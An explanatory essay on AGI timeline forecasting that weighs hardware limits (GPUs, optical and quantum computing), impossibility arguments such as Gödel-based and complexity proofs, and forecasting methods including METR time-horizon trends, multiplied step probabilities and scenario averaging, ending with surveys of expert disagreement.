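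He also argues that better algorithms can't make up the difference, because the transformer is already close to physically optimal in how it combines simple calculations on nearby data with an efficient way of gathering information from further away. This is his weakest premise, because a network could move data almost perfectly and still learn very little from each example. Much of the recent gain in efficiency also seems to come from better training data. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that even the human brain is not at the physical limit of training efficiency, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints.

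In December 2025, Dettmers concluded from these premises that scaling had one or perhaps two years left. Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising at about the same rate until at least September 2026, so the plateau had not appeared by then, but his longer estimate runs to the end of 2027.

Dettmers's last argument depends on the definition of AGI. He requires AGI to do physical work, and he considers data about the physical world too expensive to collect at the scale robots would need. This argument is relevant to HLMI but not to AGI as LEAP defines it. He adds that many of the tasks robots can't do, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth automating. That explains why nobody would build a robot to do them, but it doesn't show that such a robot is impossible.

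The essay's premises support a slowdown much better than they support its title. If GPUs stopped improving tomorrow, developers could still buy more of them and look for better ways to train models. The laws of physics also allow much more efficient chips. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation erased 1,000 bits, that would be over 100,000 times the minimum. Nobody knows how to build a useful computer anywhere near that minimum, but the brain is generally intelligent and runs on about 20 watts.

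### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers a week later. Fu is also a vice-president of Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could theoretically do, and finished models often use less than 10%. He also points out that the models in use in late 2025 came from older hardware, so they did not yet reflect what developers could do with clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

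Fu's figures show some room for improvement, but not much compared with recent growth. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, about as much as the compute used in training runs grows in a year. Low utilisation is also partly caused by the problem Dettmers describes, since chips sit idle when data doesn't reach them fast enough. Better software can reduce the waiting by reusing data and by overlapping calculation with communication, but can't eliminate it.

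Dettmers and Fu disagree less about AI's usefulness than their titles suggest. *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), their debate on the MAD Podcast, describes them as converging on the view that AI's impact comes from being useful and widely adopted. Fu thinks agents can already help write low-level GPU code, one of the hardest kinds of programming. Dettmers advises people to "use agents or be left behind". Someone can therefore expect AI to change a lot of work without expecting AGI.

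### How light multiplies

Many people who expect chips to hit a limit hope that optical computing will offer a way past it. A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs by a table of parameters called weights. To calculate one output, it multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the results.

An optical chip can do this with beams of light. A modulator sets the brightness of each beam to represent one input. The beam passes through an element that transmits a fraction of the light equal to the weight, and a detector adds up the light from all the beams. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 and weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the beams reach the detector with brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.1, and the detector reads 0.5. Because brightness can't be negative, the chip handles negative weights by sending light to another detector and subtracting its reading.

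The adjustable element can be an interferometer, which splits a beam of light in two, delays one half very slightly and recombines them. Depending on the delay, the waves reinforce or cancel each other at each exit, so changing the delay changes how much light leaves by each one. A mesh of interferometers can apply a whole table of weights as the light passes through, without charging a wire for every multiplication.

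The rest of the computer is still electronic, so the chip must turn each digital number into a voltage and then into light, and afterwards turn the light back into a current and then a digital number. Each conversion uses a fixed amount of energy, which matters less for large tables because they do more multiplications per conversion. A 10 × 10 table does 100 multiplications for 20 conversions, or 5 per conversion, while a 100 × 100 table does 50 per conversion. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis which found that optical hardware saves energy mainly when it runs large transformers that handle many requests at once.

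With large tables, too much light gets lost on the way through the chip. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, assume that each interferometer loses about 5% of the light. In a 100 × 100 mesh, a beam can pass through 101 of them, which leaves only 0.5% of the light. If each one loses 7% instead, less than 0.1% is left. The lasers have to make up for these losses, so beyond a certain size the whole chip becomes less efficient again.

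### The photonic processors of 2025

Two companies published results in *Nature* on 9 April 2025 from optical processors much larger than earlier ones. *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, from heise online, reports that until then such processors had run only simple demonstrations and could not run advanced AI models.

Lightmatter's processor has four cores, each with a 128 × 128 table of weights. According to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), it did 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power. It ran existing neural networks, including one that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 86.4% accuracy and a tiny language model that judged film reviews with 83.2% accuracy. It also played Atari games. A second company, Lightelligence, built a 64 × 64 accelerator from more than 16,000 optical components, designed to respond with very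 little delay.

Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* presents the two processors as a major leap forward and quotes the view that optical components can do useful things better than electronic chips. This is plausible for speed of response, but the measured results for energy are less impressive. The table gives the comparison by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, some of whom work at IBM, which made the electronic chip in the first row. That chip is also analog, meaning it represents numbers by physical quantities such as currents.

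| Processor | Size of weight table | Trillion operations a second per watt |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Hermes, electronic | 256 × 256 | 9.76 |
| Lightmatter, optical and electronic | 128 × 128 | 0.81 |
| Simulated optical chip with tiny rings that each filter one colour | Up to 100 × 100 | Up to 15 |
| Simulated mesh of interferometers | Up to 800 × 800 | Up to 10 |
| Simulated grid of light absorbers | Up to 100 × 100 | Up to 0.4 |

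The H100 performs nearly 3 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, more than three times Lightmatter's figure, though it is a commercial product and Lightmatter's processor is a research device. Even the simulated figures, which show what optical chips might achieve on favourable assumptions, are only about five times better than the H100's. Much larger claims usually cover only the optical part. For example, *Neuromorphic photonic computing with an electro-optic analog memory* cites the potential for each multiplication and addition to use attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules) of energy. Lightmatter's whole processor used about a million attojoules per operation.

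It is unclear how much of the multiplication in Lightmatter's processor is optical. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* describes the cores as networks of interferometers, but Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues write that light only distributes the inputs, while electronics apply the weights and add up the results. If they are right, the processor is weaker evidence that light can take over the arithmetic.

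Memory is probably the larger obstacle. Lightmatter's four cores hold 65,536 weights between them. They would have to load new weights about 1.5 million times to use each parameter of a 100-billion-parameter language model once, and those weights would come from ordinary electronic memory. Even if the arithmetic took no time or energy, the chip would still face the memory wall. Researchers are trying to build memory into the optical circuits, but recent devices are small. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that fits into a standard computer rack and has nine inputs and three outputs.

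In *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic and expect computing power and energy efficiency to improve rapidly as optical processors get larger. All five work for a company in the field. Lightmatter, however, calls its own processor a preview of what may come and says the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips.

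Light already carries data over long distances, and it could also carry it between chips and their memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* mentions two companies working on this, Celestial AI and Ayar Labs. Optical connections would ease the bottleneck that Dettmers considers decisive, without replacing the GPU. For a ten-year forecast, they seem much more important than optical arithmetic.

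### What quantum computers speed up

A quantum computer can test many possible answers in one operation, but reading the result gives only one of them, at random. Each quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing the state of 50 qubits takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, called amplitudes. A single operation can change all the amplitudes, which determine how likely each answer is. Suppose one of a million combinations opens a lock. A quantum computer could test all of them in one operation, but reading the result straight away would give the right combination once in a million attempts, which is no better than guessing.

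A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out. Grover's algorithm does this gradually and finds the combination in about 800 steps, while a conventional search needs 500,000 on average. This is called a quadratic speed-up, because the number of conventional steps grows with the square of the number of quantum steps. Some problems have a structure that allows a far larger, exponential speed-up. The best-known examples are breaking certain codes with Shor's algorithm and simulating molecules and materials.

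Quantum speed-ups are hard to prove because someone may find a better conventional method. According to *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025), the evidence for a speed-up from Shor's algorithm is strong, since mathematicians have long tried and failed to factor large numbers efficiently on ordinary computers. A quantum algorithm for recommending products also seemed to offer an exponential speed-up, until Ewin Tang found a conventional algorithm in 2018 that removed the exponential advantage. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) describes how a quantum simulation of magnetism beat brute-force calculation, and how researchers then reproduced its results on ordinary computers by exploiting the structure of the problem.

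Quantum computers are poorly suited to training language models because training uses so much data. Hoefler and colleagues, then all at Microsoft, imagine a future machine with 10,000 error-corrected qubits and very favourable properties. It could take in about 1 billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of the rate of an A100 GPU. Loading the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each would take the A100 0.16 seconds and the quantum computer 27 minutes. The quantum computer would also have to reload data for each run, because reading the qubits destroys their state. They conclude that quantum computers will be useful for problems that need a lot of calculation on little data.

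### When a quadratic speed-up pays off

Each operation on a quantum computer is also much slower than one on an ordinary chip, so a quadratic speed-up helps only with very long calculations. Suppose a problem takes *X* operations on a quantum computer that does *q* a second, and *X*² operations on an ordinary chip that does *c* a second. The quantum computer takes *X*/*q* seconds and the chip takes *X*²/*c*. The two times are equal when *X* = *c*/*q*, so the break-even time is:

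t = X / q = c / q²

With *c* = 10¹⁵ and *q* = 10⁴, this is 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. A shorter calculation would finish sooner on the ordinary chip. Hoefler and colleagues' own rates for 16-bit arithmetic, 5.5 × 10¹⁴ and 10,500 operations a second, give about two months.

Both figures assume that testing a possible answer takes one operation. If each test takes 1,000 operations, the break-even time is 1,000 times as long, so four months becomes more than three centuries. Using 1,000 ordinary chips instead of one has the same effect. Because *q* is squared, a quantum machine ten times as fast would cut the break-even time by a factor of 100. But that would only reduce three centuries to about three years, and a realistic test in machine learning takes far more than 1,000 operations.

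With a cubic speed-up, the ordinary chip needs *X*³ operations, and the break-even time falls from four months to 32 seconds for the same *c* and *q*. Hoefler and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers look for speed-ups better than quadratic. They consider many current proposals for quantum machine learning likely dead ends because these offer only quadratic speed-ups.

Later work gives little reason to change this assessment. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* predicts that quantum operations will remain slower than conventional ones, and warns that a quantum computer may be faster overall only on problems larger than anyone needs to solve. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical uses, such as chemistry, will need 10⁹ to 10¹² quantum operations, and that some recent experiments used only a few thousand. The training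 run for Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ conventional operations. These counts aren't directly comparable, because one quantum operation can achieve more than a conventional one on some problems, but predicting text doesn't appear to be one of them.

### Whether any forecast needs new hardware

None of the forecasts discussed so far depends on optical or quantum computers. New hardware would matter most to a forecaster who accepts Dettmers's view of GPUs, thinks AGI needs far more compute and still expects it to arrive. That forecaster would have to estimate how long it takes to go from a laboratory device to millions of working chips, which for optical processors is probably more than a few years. For everyone else, a possible breakthrough in optical computing adds a small chance of an earlier date. Quantum computers might help indirectly, for example by finding better materials for ordinary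 chips, but that would take too long to have much effect on forecasts for the next decade or two.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

No hardware would help if computers couldn't be intelligent. The most famous argument that they can't be starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine can apply step by step. If such a system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite) and can express ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that it can't prove. This statement, called the system's Gödel sentence, is in effect the claim that the system can't prove this very statement.

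The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, the argument is that everything a computer can prove corresponds to some formal system. If the system is consistent, the computer can't prove its Gödel sentence, but a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true. Since the same reasoning works for any computer, they conclude that no computer can match the human mind.

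The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the computer can prove that conditional statement too. To know that the sentence itself is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. This may be reasonable for a short list of axioms, but a system that captured everything a human mathematician can prove would be so complicated that nobody could be sure it contained no contradiction. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, so the system that describes them may not be consistent.

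Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the consequences for AGI would be small. Surveys define AGI by what it can do at work, and hardly any jobs require recognising the Gödel sentences of very complicated systems. A computer could lack this ability and still outperform people in every occupation. Penrose also concludes that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. Quantum computers wouldn't provide such processes, because they can't calculate anything that an ordinary computer couldn't calculate with enough time and memory.

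Gödel's theorem is one of many proven limits on computers. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists others, including problems that no program can decide and the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. These results rule out a perfect or all-knowing machine. To rule out AGI, a limit would have to apply to computers but not to people, and nobody has shown that people can decide undecidable problems or learn equally well in every imaginable world.

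### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an entrepreneur trained in medicine and mathematics, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI would have to reproduce what the human brain does. The brain is a complex system that constantly takes in energy, changes as it operates and responds differently to the same input depending on its history and surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics can't model such systems well enough to predict their behaviour, because equations are too simple and machine learning needs examples that represent future cases, which a system that keeps changing doesn't provide. They conclude that computers can't be generally intelligent, since they can only run mathematical models.

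They are right that nobody can predict in detail what a particular person will say next week, but an AI doesn't need to do that to be good at a job. A weather model can't forecast the weather on a given day next year, yet it can produce a realistic year of weather. Similarly, a program can hold a sensible conversation without predicting how any specific person would have continued it. Chess programs also beat every human player without modelling how people think.

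Landgrebe and Smith thought machines would never master conversation, because its meaning depends so heavily on context. Their book came out a few months before ChatGPT. Language models have since persuaded most judges in five-minute conversations that they are human, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the argument. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that five minutes is short, and that real mastery means adapting over months to people and circumstances that change. That objection would be close to the doubts about continual learning, an ability that AI lacks now but might acquire.

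### A proof about learning from examples

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues offered a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who wants to create human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person might do in it. Her method succeeds if it finds a program that behaves appropriately in new situations even slightly more often than chance.

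Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this task is intractable, meaning the time it needs grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. If each extra word in the description of a situation doubled the number of steps, a 300-word description would take about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. To prove intractability, they show that an efficient solution to the engineer's task would also efficiently solve a problem that computer scientists are almost certain has no efficient solution.

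The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), identifies a gap between the proof and the conclusion. The proof is introduced as being about examples of human behaviour, but it allows the examples to follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. It therefore shows at most that no efficient method can learn every such pattern, and human behaviour might be one of the easier ones.

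Some patterns are easy to generate but practically impossible to learn. For example, a computer can produce millions of encrypted messages paired with the original texts, but no known method could learn from them to decipher new messages encrypted with a good modern cipher. People can't learn such patterns from examples either, so an AI could match people without learning them. Predicting a protein's shape is intractable in general, even in simplified mathematical models, but the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well because natural proteins are not arbitrary.

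To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. They would also have to account for how real learning methods favour some patterns over others, which could make human behaviour easier to learn. Guerzhoy thinks these obstacles are fundamental. He doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning can produce AGI, and he agrees with them that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

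### How many people answer "never"

Few respondents rule AGI out. When Müller and Bostrom's survey asked when HLMI would arrive, only 4% answered "never". In Gates's interviews the share was 22%, but those respondents usually cited the state of current AI rather than a theorem or a law of physics.

A small probability of a hard limit has little effect on a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to a limit that rules out AGI. If there is no such limit, she expects AGI before 2100 and accepts LEAP's median dates for AGI arriving this century, which give a 50% date of 2050. Including the 5% chance makes her 50% date less than two years later. If she thought the limit more likely than not, she would have no 50% date.

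## How forecasters combine the reasons into a date

Most forecasters accept several of these reasons at once. Someone may expect compute to keep growing, think that AI still lacks continual learning, and allow a small chance that AGI is impossible. To get a date from these beliefs, forecasters can extend a trend, multiply the probabilities of the steps that AGI requires, or average over scenarios. People who believe similar things about AI can reach very different dates because they use different methods.

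### Extending a trend

Many recent forecasts start from the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long skilled people need for each one. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

*P* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *s* describes how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the chance is 50%. If *h* is 12 hours and *s* is 1, the model completes 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Task length always refers to the time a person takes, so the model may finish a 12-hour task much faster.

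METR first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly three and a half months, and later estimates from AISI and Anthropic are about four months. A forecaster has to decide which period to trust. The recent period is more relevant if something lasting changed in 2024, such as the arrival of reasoning models, but it includes fewer models and could reflect a temporary spurt.

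With a doubling time and a target, the date follows from counting doublings:

date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / starting horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. The table extends the trend from Opus 4.6 to three possible targets.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
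|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.8 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 | Early 2027 |
| One working year | 7.4 | Spring 2030 | Summer 2028 | Late 2027 |
| Ten working years | 10.7 | Spring 2032 | Summer 2029 | Autumn 2028 |

The doubling time affects these dates far more than the starting point does. In March 2026, a METR correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Starting 20% lower adds about a third of a doubling, which delays the dates by about six weeks if the horizon doubles every four months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four means the horizon reaches a working year almost two years sooner.

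The doubling time may also keep shrinking. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working year after 22 months instead of 30, and the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months. The example shows how much a forecast can depend on the assumed shape of the curve, though no real system will have an infinite horizon. One reply in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecast says that clear evidence of such a speed-up would be a reason to expect much shorter timelines.

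The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how such a change moves a published date. The project, which writes scenarios about AI's future, forecasts a milestone called "Automated Coder", reached when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They had switched to METR's revised horizons, added newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months.

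A simplified calculation shows why the shift was so large. In April 2026, late 2029 was about 44 months away, enough for eight doublings of five and a half months each. At four months each, eight doublings take 32 months and end in late 2028. A stronger starting model would bring the date forward a little more. The project's own model is more complicated because it uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs, but it is similarly sensitive to the doubling time. The project's dates moved only slightly earlier over the following months.

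METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails. If a test had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, a fourth success would raise the model's score on them from 60% to 80%. Longer tasks are also hard to add, because skilled people have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish its length. Forecasters who extend the trend past mid-2026 therefore rely on a curve whose latest points are poorly measured.

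In the discussion under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one reply suggests other trends that forecasters could use instead. Studies of how much faster programmers work with AI would be a better guide if they showed a steady trend. Revenue might also work, for example if income from AI coding seemed likely to overtake the combined pay of all software engineers.

### From software to other work

A forecast of when AI will complete long software tasks does not by itself give a date for AGI. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. Redwood Research treats software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as a special case, and puts those that need no new ideas in a separate group. A commenter on the AI Futures forecast doubted that AI would soon match expert mechanical engineers or architects, whose work depends on visual and spatial thinking.

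Suppose that in February 2026 the horizon for some other kind of office work was a hundredth of the software horizon, or about 7 minutes. It would need 10.4 doublings to reach a working month. If it also doubled every four months, it would get there in 2029, only about two years after software, but if it doubled once a year, it would get there in 2036. A forecaster who knows how far behind AI is at the other work, but not how quickly it is improving, can therefore be badly misled.

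Some forecasters avoid making a separate estimate for every field by assuming that AI which can do AI research will speed up progress everywhere. They still have to estimate the time between AI completing long software tasks and automating research. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Even if it did, he thought it was unlikely to go from there to fully automating AI research in time. If full automation did come before 2028, he thought it would most likely involve a fairly large breakthrough that broke the trend. He later revised his views after Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 exceeded his expectations.

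### Multiplying the necessary steps

Forecasters can also list everything that has to happen before AGI and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require large-scale use by 2043. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

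| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They invent a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Industry massively expands the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
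| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten steps | 0.4% |

The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AGI was likely eventually, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. They acknowledged that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Multiplying ten 80% chances gives 11%, and multiplying ten 90% chances gives 35%.

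Multiplying the chances of separate steps can give a result that is much too low if the steps share a cause and the forecaster ignores it. Suppose AGI needs five steps, and AI research has an even chance of going well or badly. If it goes well, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if it goes badly, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying five of these gives 3%. The true joint chance is about 30%, because all five steps usually succeed when research goes well. To get this answer by multiplication, the forecaster has to use 82% for the second step, assuming the first succeeds, and about 90% for each later step, assuming all the earlier ones succeed.

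Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and say they adjusted their probabilities. For example, they assume that a world on track for AGI will build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world. They also expect such a world to have more regulation, a greater risk of war and more danger from engineered pandemics, all of which lower the estimate. Including these effects is reasonable. The remaining disagreement is about whether they raised the technical probabilities enough, and nobody can check this from the arithmetic.

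Critics also object that the list leaves out other routes to AGI, because unusual success at one step could make up for failure at another. If AI learned slowly but cheaply, developers might run thousands of copies in parallel and combine what the copies learned. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are generic and don't assume a particular algorithm, but they think parallel training needs new techniques, since people learn many skills through a sequence of attempts and feedback. Self-driving cars give this view some support, because they have needed huge amounts of driving to learn what teenagers learn in a few months. But much office work is easier to simulate than traffic, so their 40% for fast learning seems low for that work.

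The 16% for running costs has the largest effect on the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and give an 80% chance that AGI will need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times that number. They think current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expect it to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. Running costs would therefore be low enough only if AGI needed much less computation than the brain.

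Existing language models are evidence that this is more plausible than they thought. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so at 100 tokens a second it uses 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. Their estimate for the brain is at least 5 million times higher, yet models of roughly this kind can already do some demanding intellectual work. These models aren't AGI, and AGI may need far more computation, but their success is a good reason to raise the 16%.

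Raising the estimate for running costs to 80% would bring the total to only 2%. To get above 10%, a critic could also raise fast learning and the expansion of production to 80% and algorithms to 90%. These changes are less extreme than they look if all four depend on how well AI research goes. Part of the remaining difference comes from the definition, since dropping the requirements for robots and mass production would raise the original estimate from 0.4% to 1.4%. The list helps show where two people disagree, but the final percentage is too sensitive to errors in the same direction.

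### Averaging over scenarios

A third procedure treats different routes to AGI as alternatives. The forecaster gives each scenario a probability, estimates the chance of AGI by a certain year within it, and adds up the results. Take a forecaster at the end of 2026 who wants the chance of AGI by the end of 2035:

- She gives a 40% chance that current methods are enough. If they are, she thinks AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035, which contributes 28 percentage points.
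- She gives a 50% chance that AGI needs one breakthrough. She thinks it has a 4% chance of coming each year, and that developers will then need three years to build on it. It must therefore come within six years, which has a chance of 1 − 0.96⁶, or 22%. This contributes 11 points.
- She gives a 10% chance that AGI will never arrive, which contributes nothing.

The total is about 39%. To find her 50% date, she also needs estimates for years after 2035. Suppose that, if current methods are enough, the chance that AGI has arrived rises steadily from 70% in 2035 to 90% in 2045. Her total then reaches 50% in 2040. The next table shows what happens when she changes her mind about the breakthrough.

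| Current methods are enough | One breakthrough is needed | Chance of the breakthrough each year | AGI by 2035 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 4% | 39% | 2040 |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 51% | About 2035 |
| 20% | 70% | 4% | 29% | 2044 |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 47% | 2036 |

Raising the yearly chance of a breakthrough from 4% to 10% adds 12 percentage points to the chance of AGI by 2035. Shifting 20 points of probability from "current methods are enough" to "one breakthrough is needed" subtracts 10 points. How often breakthroughs come therefore matters about as much as whether AGI needs one. When breakthroughs are more common, at 10% a year, needing one matters much less, and the same shift subtracts only about 5 points.

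Forecasters have little basis for choosing the yearly rate, since reasoning models arrived quickly while continual learning remains unsolved after decades. A constant rate is also a simplification, because the rate could rise as more people and AI systems work on the problem, or fall if researchers have already found the easier ideas.

The forecaster in the example is considerably more optimistic than the median LEAP expert, whose answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Her figures are only illustrative, but the procedure clearly shows which beliefs she would have to change to match LEAP. She could also use the other procedures within this one, by drawing on a trend in time horizons to help estimate the 70% and by multiplying probabilities within a scenario that needs several steps. The main danger is leaving out a scenario, such as one in which AGI needs two breakthroughs in a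 row.

### What divides forecasters

Forecasters can disagree about any of these inputs, and each one is also unsure of their own. LEAP measures both kinds of variation. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers to a question, combined the distributions, and split the variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' averages

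Suppose one expert's forecast for AGI averages around 2035 and another's around 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, or a variance of 100. Each average is 10 years from the midpoint, 2045, so the variance between the two averages is also 100.

LEAP's experts came close to this even split: across the first three surveys, 49% of the variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. These surveys asked about topics such as AI's share of electricity use and its scores in mathematics, so the split for AGI dates could differ. The split also varies by question. For the share of American work hours that AI will assist, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 53% in those for 2030, so disagreement between experts made up a larger share for the later year.

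The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, and found statistically significant differences in 32, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences, but they showed no sign of a large divide between, for example, optimistic engineers and sceptical economists.

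In their written rationales, many experts who expected rapid progress by 2030 emphasised how consistently AI had improved as developers used more compute and data. One cited METR's results as showing the time horizon growing 4- to 10-fold each year, or doubling every three and a half to six months. Many also mentioned that AI might speed up its own development. Experts who expected slow progress tended to emphasise the cost of compute, shortages of energy and good training data, and the need for a new paradigm that they didn't expect soon.

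Experts also drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. One thought progress since ChatGPT did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while another called the progress of the last three years "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. Experts who gave a low probability that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. Those who gave a high probability mostly ignored this record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

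Forecasters who expect fast progress tend to extend recent trends, while those who expect slow progress pay more attention to the conditions that progress must meet and to how rarely similar things have happened. More data won't necessarily resolve their disagreement. METR (2025), which ran a pilot survey on this problem with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They group the main disputes into three questions: whether current approaches can reach AGI, how fast capabilities will grow, and how fast AI will transform society.

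### Disagreement about economic effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, separates disagreement about AI's capabilities from disagreement about its effects. It describes three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy both overall and within each scenario.

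Respondents gave their own probabilities, so the study avoids the problem with LEAP's earlier question about how panelists would vote. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance. When LEAP gave its economists a shortened version of the survey in February 2026, their median was 20%. The medians may differ because the economists were chosen differently or because LEAP's survey probably ran after most of the other answers had come in.

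Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will exist. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects the economy to grow by 4% a year in 2050, but a quarter expect 3% or less and another quarter expect 7% or more. Differences between the scenarios for AI progress account for less than 5% of the total variance in experts' growth forecasts for 2050. Disagreement between experts within the scenarios accounts for about 26%, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

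The study broke down the variance in economic forecasts, so experts may still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Many expect growth to be only a percentage point or two higher after rapid AI progress than after slow progress, so even a large change in their AGI date would barely affect their growth forecast.

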